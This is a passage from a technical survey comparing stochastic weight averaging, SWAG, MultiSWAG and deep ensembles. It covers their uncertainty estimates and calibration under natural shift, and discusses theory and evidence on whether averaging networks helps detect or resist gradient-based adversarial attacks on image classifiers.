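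Flatness is a disputed explanation for SWA's gains. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, multiplying all the weights and biases feeding a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 would not change the predictions. But the solution would look sharper, because a change of a given size in the outgoing weights would have ten times the effect. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, credit this objection to a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues. Using measures of flatness that such rescaling doesn't affect, they found that common training aids such as data augmentation often led to sharper solutions that were more accurate and better calibrated. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that methods designed to find flat solutions can generalise poorly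 even on simple convex problems. Neither work tests SWA, so its measured gains stand, but flatness may not cause them.

A simpler explanation is that averaging removes noise that a high learning rate leaves in the weights. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested two methods related to SWA, a rolling average and an exponential moving average, on seven large tasks. The averaged weights performed much like weights from a run whose learning rate was lowered earlier. On average, they reached the target score in 78% of the usual number of steps, but the best final scores improved only slightly.

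Both explanations are about changes to the weights. A network can tolerate small changes to its weights and still be very sensitive to the small changes an attacker makes to an image, so flatness alone is no reason to expect SWA to resist attacks.

### What the average leaves out

SWA yields one network, so its only measure of uncertainty is that network's output probabilities. In the entropy formula for M members, M is 1 and the average prediction is the single prediction, so model uncertainty is exactly zero for every input. Averaging the weights can make the output probabilities better or worse calibrated, but it doesn't produce multiple predictions whose disagreement could be measured.

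The recorded networks did disagree, and averaging their weights cancels most of that disagreement. Write each recorded set of weights as wᵢ = w_SWA + Δᵢ, where the deviations Δᵢ sum to zero. If f is the predicted probability of some class, then for small deviations

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w_SWA) + ∇f(w_SWA) · Δᵢ

When we average over i, the last term vanishes. The SWA network's prediction therefore differs from the average of the separate predictions only by terms of order Δ², while the separate predictions differ from one another by terms of order Δ. For example, if a prediction depends on one weight through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the recorded values are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the four predictions range from 0.690 to 0.769 and average 0.730. The averaged weight gives almost the same prediction, 0.731, but that single number doesn't show how much the four predictions vary.

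Izmailov and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-100 that averaging networks' weights approximates averaging their predictions. Successive networks from one training run gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images. A network with their average weights agreed with their averaged predictions on 95.3%. SWA can therefore stand in for the averaged prediction using less compute, but it does not show how much the networks' predictions vary.

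Some papers nevertheless use the term "stochastic weight averaging" when the uncertainty comes from SWAG. One is *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues, 2023), which tests both methods on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It uses a single network's probabilities for SWA and the average of 20 sampled networks for SWAG. On one dataset, the cross-entropy between the predictions and the labels of five human annotators was 0.83 with ordinary training, 0.75 with SWA and 0.69 with SWAG (lower is better). A study that reports a covariance or a number of sampled networks has used SWAG or something like it, even if its title mentions only stochastic weight averaging.

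### From an average to a distribution

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fitted a normal distribution to the weights recorded during SWA. Its mean is the SWA solution. To get the variance of each weight, they also kept a running average of its square:

σ² = (average of w²) − (average of w)²

For the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the squares are 1.00, 1.44, 0.64 and 1.00. The mean is 1.0, the second moment is 4.08/4 = 1.02, and the variance is 1.02 − 1.00 = 0.02. SWAG-Diagonal, the simpler version of the method, draws every weight independently from its own normal distribution.

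SWAG-Diagonal draws each weight independently, so it ignores correlations between weights. Suppose that a second weight takes the values 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, so that the two always sum to 2. If the network's output depends only on the sum, it never changed during the run. SWAG-Diagonal still gives the sum a variance of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, so the networks it samples disagree even though the recorded networks didn't.

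A full covariance matrix would capture these relationships, but for a million weights it would have a trillion entries. SWAG instead keeps the last K deviations, each of which is the difference between the recorded weights and their running average at that time:

Dᵢ = wᵢ − w̄ᵢ

With these K vectors as the columns of a matrix D, the covariance is

Σ = ½ · [ Σ_diag + D Dᵀ / (K − 1) ]

where Σ_diag holds the separate variances. The second term in the brackets is called low-rank because it allows variation in at most K directions. SWAG uses the running average because the final one isn't known until training ends.

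Both terms contain the variance of each weight, so SWAG halves their total to avoid counting it twice. In the example, the running averages are 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, so the deviations are 0, 0.1, −0.2 and 0. With K = 4, the low-rank term is (0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.0167. The two terms add up to 0.0367, nearly twice the recorded variance of 0.02, and halving that gives 0.0183. For the pair of weights whose sum never changed, SWAG gives the sum a variance of 0.02 instead of zero, which is half the error of SWAG-Diagonal.

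To draw a network, SWAG uses random numbers from a standard normal distribution:

w̃ = w_SWA + (1/√2) · σ ∘ z₁ + D z₂ / √(2(K − 1))

Here ∘ means multiplication weight by weight. The vector z₁ has one random number for every weight, while z₂ has only K random numbers, which all the weights share, and this sharing preserves their joint movement. The user then recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics for each drawn network and takes a simple average of the networks' predictions. Maddox and colleagues generally used K = 20 and drew 30 networks. The drawn networks serve as ensemble members, so their total uncertainty and model uncertainty are calculated with the same formulas as for a deep ensemble.

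Later papers don't all use the same covariance formula. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), a paper on predicting forces between atoms, prints the factor of one half on the diagonal term only. In the one-weight example, that raises the variance from 0.0183 to 0.0267. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) replaces the one half with an adjustable factor. Two studies of "SWAG" can therefore report different amounts of uncertainty from the same training run.

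The fluctuations of SGD match the Bayesian posterior under idealised conditions, including a bowl-shaped loss and a particular learning rate. Maddox and colleagues found that these conditions fail for deep networks. At the end of training, the loss still curved downwards in some directions, and the learning rate required by the theory was at least ten times too high to use. Their better evidence for SWAG is that the region of low loss was widest in the directions where SWAG's variance was largest. But one run explores few of the millions of possible directions, and they expect SWAG to understate the variance in most of the others.

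### One solution or several

All SWAG samples lie around a single solution, whereas the members of a deep ensemble usually occupy several basins. Thirty SWAG samples may therefore provide less information than five separately trained networks. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that methods covering several basins consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

MultiSWAG covers several basins and also samples within each. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, trained M networks from different random starts, fitted a SWAG distribution to each, and gave every distribution equal weight:

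q(w) = (1/M) Σₘ N(w; μₘ, Σₘ)

They drew 20 networks from each distribution, so five runs give 100 members. Model uncertainty is the average disagreement within a run plus the disagreement between the runs' average predictions. Suppose two networks from one run predict a class with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and two from another run predict it with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The model uncertainty of all four is 0.204 nats. Of this, 0.008 comes from within the runs and 0.196 from between them, so using either run alone would have missed nearly all of it. If the two runs had made similar predictions, disagreement within them would have made up a larger share.

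One of Wilson and Izmailov's experiments shows the benefit of using several basins. They shuffled a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training labels and trained networks of increasing width. As the networks grew, test error with SWAG fell, rose and fell again, while test error with MultiSWAG fell throughout.

Wilson and Izmailov also proposed MultiSWA, a deep ensemble that averages the predictions of several separately trained SWA networks. Because it is an ensemble, it gives a measure of model uncertainty, which plain SWA does not.

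### Costs and settings

SWAG saves training time but needs more storage and more computation for each prediction. The table again assumes a network with 100 million weights, and the usual settings of K = 20 with 30 samples for SWAG and 20 per run for MultiSWAG:

| Method | Training runs | Copies of the weights | Storage (GB) | Networks per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
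| SWAG-Diagonal | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 30 |
| SWAG | 1 | 22 | 8.8 | 30 |
| Deep ensemble or MultiSWA, 5 runs | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| MultiSWAG, 5 runs | 5 | 110 | 44 | 100 |

SWAG stores K + 2 vectors: K deviations, the mean and the second moment. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) gives the same count. In a regression test in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), SWAG needed about 3.6 times as much storage as a deep ensemble. Each sampled network also needs a pass over training data to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics. Maddox and colleagues found this step necessary, though on ImageNet they used only a tenth of the training images for it. They recommend SWAG when training time is limited but predictions can be slow, as with some medical images.

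SWAG's spread also depends on the learning rate. Consider one weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, and let the gradient noise have variance s². A step with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηh) and adds noise of variance η²s². The variance V of the weight stops changing when

V = (1 − ηh)² V + η²s², which gives V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

With h = s = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.053, and a rate of 0.01 gives 0.005. The apparent uncertainty about the weight differs by a factor of about ten, even though the data and loss are the same. A raw SWAG variance therefore depends partly on training choices such as the learning rate.

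Users can correct for this by rescaling the covariance. Of the factors Maddox and colleagues tried with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, 0.5 and 0.25 gave the best NLL. They say SWAG has an advantage over temperature scaling because it needs no held-out data, but they also suggest using such data to choose the learning rate and the number of samples. With the same network, SWAG matched SWA's NLL with about three samples but needed about thirty for stable accuracy.

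Rank seems to matter less, at least for accuracy. In a test with a smaller network on CIFAR-100, 30 samples reached the accuracy of SWA even with a low rank K. This doesn't show how many deviations SWAG needs for useful uncertainty, since nearly identical networks could be just as accurate.

Recent users have kept close to the original settings. For instance, *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale* (2026) records weights after each of 40 epochs of further training, draws 30 networks, and uses the spread in their outputs to filter out uncertain predictions.

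With very little data, SWAG can fail altogether. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained small regression networks on subsets of a synthetic dataset, using 50 random subsets of each size. With 30 training examples, SWAG averaged 1.40 and deep ensembles 0.22 on the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. With 500, the scores were almost equal, at 0.175 and 0.170. The SWAG averages for the smallest training sets leave out runs in which SGD failed to converge, so they understate how unreliable the method was at those sizes.

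## How do the two methods compare on ordinary and naturally shifted data?

SWAG usually gives better probabilities than SWA or an ordinary network, and a deep ensemble usually beats SWAG when both run the same number of networks for each prediction. The differences are modest on ordinary test data and larger under natural shift, where every method does much worse. None of the tests below involves an attacker.

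### SWAG against one network and several

In 2019, Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with ordinary training, SWA, and SWA followed by temperature scaling. Each cell below gives the ECE and then the NLL, and lower is better for both. STL-10 contains photographs from nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10 but has a different mix of images.

| Test data and network | Ordinary training | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG |
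|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.187 / 1.731 | 0.151 / 1.278 | 0.029 / 1.039 | 0.040 / 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.048 / 0.796 | 0.068 / 0.668 | 0.022 / 0.613 | 0.011 / 0.608 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.048 / 0.872 | 0.061 / 0.868 | 0.018 / 0.823 | 0.028 / 0.821 |
| STL-10, Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.156 / 1.131 | 0.141 / 1.005 | 0.137 / 0.971 | 0.102 / 0.871 |

On data like the training data, temperature scaling brings SWA's calibration close to SWAG's, and SWA runs one network per prediction instead of 30. On STL-10, temperature scaling hardly helps, because the temperature was chosen using CIFAR-10 images. SWAG does better there, but its ECE still rises from 0.009 on CIFAR-10 to 0.102. Part of the rise comes from pictures of monkeys, a class that CIFAR-10 lacks, so every prediction on them is wrong.

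SWAG improves on SWA almost entirely in its probabilities, and its accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of SWA's in all these tests. SWA alone can make the probabilities worse. It raised the ECE of two of the networks in the table, and it separated familiar from unfamiliar images poorly when Maddox and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. They measured the distance between the entropies of the two groups with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was 3.31 for SWAG, 3.14 for ordinary training and 1.68 for SWA.

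Maddox and colleagues also compared SWAG with deep ensembles, using a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of three ordinary networks was more accurate than one SWAG model (82.1% against 79.9%) but had a worse NLL (0.692 against 0.660). Using five networks lowered the ensemble's NLL to 0.648, while three SWAG models together reached 0.618. The three-network ensemble probably had a worse NLL despite its higher accuracy because its confidence was badly scaled, which temperature scaling might have fixed. Maddox and colleagues say that deep ensembles often do somewhat better than SWAG, but take several times as much computation to train.

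### How many ensemble members is SWAG worth?

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that NLL can rank methods in almost any order unless each method first gets its best temperature. They split the test set in half, chose the temperature on one half, scored the other, and averaged the results over five random splits. They then converted each score into a number of ensemble members:

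DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL(ensemble of l networks) ≥ CLL(method with k samples)

DEE stands for deep ensemble equivalent, and CLL is the average log-likelihood after temperature scaling, which is the NLL with its sign reversed. Suppose an ensemble of two networks has a CLL of −0.70, an ensemble of three has −0.66, and SWAG with 30 samples has −0.68. SWAG then has a DEE of 2.5, found by interpolating between the two ensemble sizes.

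The tests covered four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The methods fell into three groups, with those that collect networks from several basins during one long run closest to deep ensembles, SWAG in the middle group, and dropout in the lowest. Most methods needed dozens of samples to match a few separately trained networks, and those confined to one basin, like SWAG, stopped improving as the number of samples grew.

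This comparison uses the same number of networks per prediction for each method, so it doesn't account for SWAG's shorter training time. Across the models Ashukha and colleagues tested, the calibrated log-likelihood also correlated with accuracy at above 0.95, so a method with a high DEE may simply be more accurate.

A method that needs even less computation is to run one network on several random crops and reflections of the same picture and average the predictions. On ImageNet, this came surprisingly close to a deep ensemble that averaged the same number of predictions. Some of the benefit of ensembles on ordinary images therefore doesn't require varying the weights.

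### Raising the severity

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the test of natural shift that most later work follows. They trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling, dropout and variational methods, but did not include SWAG.

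At low severity, most methods had similarly low calibration errors. As severity increased, accuracy and calibration worsened for all of them, but deep ensembles held up best on both. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although using up to 50 still helped. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on clean images but poorly calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. It uses a single number to correct the average overconfidence on clean data, and that number doesn't change when blur makes the network less accurate but leaves it nearly as confident.

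One exception was a test on MNIST digits that the researchers rotated or moved sideways. A variational method had the best Brier score under strong shift despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, so the best method on clean data is not always the best on shifted data.

Even deep ensembles degrade a great deal. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at the highest corruption level:

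| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.034 | 0.323 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.007 | 0.206 |

The ensemble classified only 57.5% of the corrupted images correctly. If overconfidence accounts for all of its ECE, its average confidence on those images was about 78%, and a user who had checked its calibration on clean images would have expected about half as many errors as it made. Its average total uncertainty rose from 0.136 nats on clean images to 0.593 on corrupted ones, and its model uncertainty rose from 0.037 to 0.176, but these increases were too small to match the loss of accuracy.

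### Adding SWAG to an ensemble

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) ran the same kind of test on MultiSWAG, using a 20-layer network and corrupted CIFAR-10. Each method used ten training runs, and MultiSWAG drew 20 networks from each run. MultiSWAG had the best NLL, followed by MultiSWA and then the ordinary deep ensemble, and the differences grew with the severity of the corruption. At high severity, MultiSWAG also had the lowest ECE.

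MultiSWAG's lead over the deep ensemble comes from averaging weights and from sampling. MultiSWA used ten networks per prediction, as the ensemble did, so its gain came from averaging weights. Any further gain for MultiSWAG came from sampling, which required 200 networks per prediction. An organisation that can complete ten training runs but can use only ten networks per prediction could still use MultiSWA.

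*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a larger comparison, gives a less tidy result for CIFAR-10 at the highest corruption level:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Direction of the error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 68.9% | 0.217 | Overconfident | 1.494 |
| SWAG | 69.6% | 0.018 | Slightly overconfident | 0.927 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.3% | 0.075 | Overconfident | 0.937 |
| MultiSWAG | 72.8% | 0.082 | Underconfident | 0.841 |

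The deep ensemble is the most accurate, and SWAG is by far the best calibrated. MultiSWAG, which combines several SWAG models, has the best NLL, but combining them made the calibration worse.

### Averaging lowers confidence

The reason is that the confidence of an averaged prediction can't exceed the average confidence of the members:

maxₖ p̄ₖ ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘₖ

An ensemble's confidence equals the average confidence of its members only if some class is a top choice for every member. Any disagreement about the label lowers the ensemble's confidence below that average, while its accuracy is usually higher than the members'. Averaging therefore corrects for overconfidence in the members, but it makes the ensemble underconfident if they are already calibrated.

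Averaging predictions can improve calibration when the members are overconfident and worsen it when they are already calibrated. Suppose three members are each right 80% of the time on a two-class problem and make their mistakes independently, so that a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If each member always has a confidence of 0.99, its ECE is 0.19. The averaged confidence is 0.99 when all three agree and 0.66 when one disagrees, which gives the ensemble an ECE of only 0.07. If each member instead has a confidence of 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated, but the ensemble is underconfident and has an ECE of 0.19. Its averaged confidence is 0.8 when all three agree, where its accuracy is 98.5%, and 0.6 when one disagrees, where its accuracy is 80%.

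Comparisons against uncorrected single networks therefore overstate the advantage of deep ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, studied training with little data and found that ensembling does not by itself improve calibration. Once the members are calibrated, the ensemble's advantage in calibration narrows and can reverse. They recommend averaging the predictions first, then applying temperature scaling. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that giving all members one shared temperature before averaging works about as well if the temperature is chosen for the ensemble as a whole.

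Large recent networks show the same effect. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, trained three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and tested them on ImageNet. A single network was already well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.01. Combining the three in an ensemble raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2% but also raised the ECE to 0.03. Temperature scaling brought the ECE back to 0.01.

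The ensemble remained better for selective prediction, with an AURC of 0.044 compared with 0.050 for one network. If the system may make errors on up to 5% of the images it accepts, the single network can accept 64.2% of all images and the ensemble 67.6%. Temperature scaling improved the ensemble's calibration on ImageNet but removed most of its advantage in detecting images from very different datasets. The AUROC for this task was 90.8% with one network and 92.1% with the ensemble, but only 91.2% with the ensemble after scaling.

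### Sleep recordings, clouds and sentences

Synthetic blur and noise may not resemble the shifts that users encounter. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested SWA, SWAG, deep ensembles, MultiSWA, MultiSWAG and four other methods on recordings of sleeping rodents. The networks classified each four-second window as wakefulness or one of two kinds of sleep. The training data came from ordinary mice, and the shifted data from mice with narcolepsy, from other laboratories with different equipment, and from rats.

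Methods that cover several basins did best with both network designs in the study. Averaging over networks generally improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted recordings, but improved them only modestly on the ordinary ones. It also often improved selective prediction and the detection of faulty signals. Four of the five shifted groups contained only four to eight day-long recordings, so small differences between methods in those groups are weak evidence.

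Sørensen and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty was higher where two human scorers disagreed, and found that averaging over networks did not improve detection of those cases. Talman and colleagues, working with pairs of sentences, found that SWAG matched human labels better than ordinary training did. The gain was larger when the test sentences came from a different collection, with cross-entropy falling from 1.13 to 0.80. These results do not necessarily conflict, because cross-entropy improves whenever an overconfident model becomes less confident, even if it does so equally on every sentence. Detecting disagreement requires more uncertainty on the disputed cases than on the others.

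The sentence results also show that SWA does not always help on shifted data. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7% on one unfamiliar collection, and SWAG reached 79.3%. On another collection, where the ordinary model was only 56.6% accurate, SWA and SWAG were both slightly less accurate.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave deep ensembles a harder test by adding clouds to the satellite images fed to large pretrained models. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling barely changed one model's ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. An ensemble of separately trained probes, which are small classifiers on top of the pretrained model, reduced the calibration error but left much of it. A probe based on a Gaussian process, a method whose uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. Ensemble members that share a pretrained model may also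 share its mistakes about clouds, which would limit how much the ensemble can correct.

In regression without shift, *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) compared SWAG with MultiSWAG built from ten training runs. On a dataset of building energy use, the continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) was 0.361 for SWAG and 0.326 for MultiSWAG. MultiSWAG was among the best two of six methods on four of eight datasets. The extra training runs helped, but a different kind of method, which used random attention, was also among the best two on four datasets.

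### Would one larger network do as well?

Ensembles might have lower error and better probabilities under shift because their members disagree, or simply because they are stronger models. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue for the second explanation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

They began with the Brier-score version of the uncertainty split, in which model uncertainty is the variance of the members' predictions. They measured this variance for ensembles of five networks on ordinary and shifted images. It was higher on shifted images, as expected, but nearly the same when they compared ordinary and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. Disagreement between members therefore added little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

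The figures from Zamyatin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Model uncertainty made up 27% of the ensemble's total uncertainty on clean CIFAR-10 images, 30% on corrupted ones and 33% on SVHN house numbers. It rose a lot in absolute terms, but mostly alongside a general rise in uncertainty. These averages are a much weaker test than matching images one by one, and they don't rule out a small extra signal from model uncertainty.

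Variance also has an exact meaning in terms of performance:

average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = variance of the members' predictions

If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and the first class is correct, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble predicts (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.50. The improvement is 0.32, which equals the variance, and it would be the same if the second class were correct. Variance therefore measures how much averaging helps on each image. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network that had almost the same overall Brier score, to test whether a larger network helps on the same images. The ensemble's and the wider network's improvements over one small network, measured image by image, had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected version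 of the test set.

Among single networks, accuracy on ordinary data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data. Abe and colleagues plotted this relationship for 137 networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet, then added deep ensembles of four networks. The ensembles fell on the same line, so they did better under shift by about as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary data predicted. The same held for NLL, the Brier score and a measure of calibration, and for ensembles that mixed different network designs.

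An earlier result from Ovadia and colleagues seems to contradict this. They doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium to high corruption. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights in a typical layer, while their ensemble had ten times as many weights as one network. The wider network may also have been less accurate than the ensemble on clean images, and Abe and colleagues' claim is about networks that match an ensemble's performance.

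A stronger reply, which Abe and colleagues accept, is practical. Training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, whereas training the same network five times reliably improves on a single copy. Their results are also consistent with an ensemble outperforming its own members. But for the networks and shifts they tested, they rule out treating disagreement as a separate warning that works when the members' own confidence fails. They also found that exact Bayesian inference, on problems simple enough to allow it, does produce extra variance on shifted data after the same adjustment, which weakens the case for interpreting an ensemble's spread as a Bayesian posterior.

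### Fixed shifts and chosen inputs

Good performance on these benchmarks does not settle what happens under attack. A corruption program blurs an image in the same way whichever model will see it, and the benchmark averages over images x and corruptions T:

benchmark loss = average over x and T of L(θ, T(x), y)

An attacker instead looks for the worst allowed change to each image, and the loss there can be high even when the benchmark average is low. Suppose that only one in a million allowed changes to an image produces a confident error. A benchmark that drew 100,000 changes at random would have about a 10% chance of including one, whereas an attacker can use the gradient to search for one directly. The linear relationship that Abe and colleagues found between ordinary and shifted accuracy also comes from images that nobody selected to fool the networks in question, so it can't predict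 how an ensemble and an equally accurate single network would compare under attack.

Some papers do not clearly separate natural shifts from adversarial attacks. Ashukha and colleagues list adversarial attacks alongside blur and rotation as forms of out-of-domain data, and say that Ovadia and colleagues explored that setting thoroughly. However, Ovadia and colleagues tested fixed corruptions and unfamiliar datasets and did not test attacks.

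Attacks also make methods harder to compare. A corruption benchmark gives SWAG and a deep ensemble the same images, but an attacker may make new inputs for each model. Ashukha and colleagues warn that detection scores such as AUROC may then be misleading. If SWAG scored 0.9 and the ensemble 0.8, the ensemble might have the worse detector, or its inputs might have been harder to detect.

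## Why might averaging over networks expose an attack, and why might it fail to?

Averaging might help for two main reasons. Adversarial inputs may lie away from the training data, where training does not force the members to agree. A change that causes an error in one member may also not cause one in another, so their gradients may partly cancel and leave an attacker with little gradient to follow. Both arguments work in simple cases but weaken when the attacker can adjust many pixels at once or when the members share weaknesses.

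### Leaving the training data

Training determines a network's predictions only where there are data. Suppose a network's first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, and one pixel is black, coded as 0, in every training image, as the corners of handwritten digits usually are. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the pixel's value times an error signal, so the gradient for this pixel's weights is always zero. These weights keep their random starting values unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights. If someone then brightens the pixel, each member of a deep ensemble reacts according to its own random weights. One may raise its score for a 3 while another lowers it, and this disagreement exposes the attack.

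The same idea applies to real images, though they follow subtler rules. They fill only a small part of the space of possible images, often called the data manifold, and training does little to constrain how predictions change in directions that leave it. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, note that if a network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, the loss has no slope along it. Any gradient an attacker could use must therefore point off the manifold.

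This supports the claim that adversarial inputs move away from the training data, but not the claim that members disagree about them. An attacker chooses the direction deliberately and, with a hundred black pixels instead of one, can search for a combination of changes that pushes all five members towards the same wrong answer. The attacker has five conditions to meet and a hundred values to adjust, and a colour photograph has thousands of values.

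The early evidence was mixed at best. Feng and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 detector by Feinman and colleagues, which used the uncertainty of dropout networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, broke that detector and nine others, many of which failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. It concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not. In 2018, Bekasov and Murray found that carefully sampled Bayesian networks had high uncertainty on adversarial inputs, but only on simplified synthetic data. That year, Grosse and colleagues attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier, a model that many people would expect to be uncertain about inputs far from its training data.

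### Gradients that partly cancel

Suppose an attacker follows the average of the members' input gradients, ḡ = (1/M) Σₘ gₘ. Let every gradient have length g, and let the cosine of the angle between any two be ρ. Squaring the average gives M terms of g² and M(M − 1) terms of ρg², so

‖ḡ‖² = (1/M²) · [M g² + M(M − 1) ρ g²]

‖ḡ‖ = g √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

| Cosine ρ | 5 members | 30 members | Limit for many members |
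|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45g | 0.18g | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77g | 0.72g | 0.71g |
| 0.9 | 0.96g | 0.95g | 0.95g |

Adding members to an ensemble shortens the average gradient a lot only if the members' gradients are nearly unrelated. If the cosine similarity between their gradients is 0.5, going from five members to thirty hardly shortens it.

A shorter gradient doesn't by itself stop an attacker, who needs only its direction. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry, so a tiny gradient moves the pixels as far as a large one. The same step does have less effect, though, because a small step of length r along ḡ raises the average loss by about r‖ḡ‖. If an ensemble has five members with unrelated gradients, the attacker has to move about 2.2 times as far as against one network for the same rise in loss. That may defeat an attack that only just succeeds, but attacks on ordinary networks need much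 smaller changes than researchers usually allow.

Nor does partial cancellation make the members disagree. The rate at which member m's loss rises along the average gradient is

gₘ · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖ = g √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

which is the same for every member. Even if the five gradients are all at right angles to each other, one step along their average harms all five equally. If the attacker picks one wrong label and lowers the loss on that label instead, the same formula applies, and all the members move towards the same mistake. For the average gradient to vanish, the members' gradients must oppose each other, with ρ = −1/(M − 1), or −0.25 for five members. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this, though some methods train members to differ in this way.

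### A theorem about exact averaging

Under ideal conditions, the cancellation is complete. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, considered networks averaged over their exact posterior and stated that, at almost every point x on the data manifold,

average over w of ∇ₓL(x, w) = 0

Their argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training reaches zero loss on the manifold, so every remaining slope points off it.
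2. For any network with a given slope off the manifold, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope.
3. A prior that favours neither network gives both the same posterior weight, so their slopes cancel.

Bortolussi and colleagues, a team with the same members, later described the cancellation as something the earlier paper had only conjectured. Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. In the simplest case, its average prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs xₙ:

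m(x) = Σₙ αₙ k(x · xₙ)

where k is a smooth function and training determines the weights αₙ. The slope of this prediction in a direction v is

Σₙ αₙ k′(x · xₙ) (v · xₙ)

If all the training inputs lie on a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, then every v · xₙ is zero, and so is the slope, regardless of the number of training examples. Unlimited data are needed only to bring the loss to zero everywhere on the manifold, which also removes the slope along the manifold.

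Neither deep ensembles nor SWAG meets these conditions. Both use finite networks and finite data, and neither samples from the exact posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that averaging over an arbitrary distribution of weights isn't enough, because the slopes cancel only if each is exactly as probable as its opposite. Photographs don't form a flat subspace either, since the average of two photographs generally isn't a photograph. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because distant training examples often have little influence on a prediction, but they don't prove it.

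Even networks drawn from the exact posterior could still be attacked. Under the theorem, the slopes average to zero over the posterior, but their variance generally stays positive. Five networks drawn from it have slopes that are unrelated on average, and the mean of those five slopes has length 0.45g, as shown in the table above. An attacker who knows which five networks were drawn can follow that mean slope. The theorem also covers only points on the manifold, whereas PGD from a random start begins off it.

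The theory does describe small problems well. In one of Bortolussi and colleagues' tests, each training example had two inputs that were always equal, so the data lay on a line. They averaged networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the slow reference method, and measured the slope at right angles to the line:

| Hidden units | Average of HMC samples | One network trained by SGD |
|---|---|---|
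| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 |

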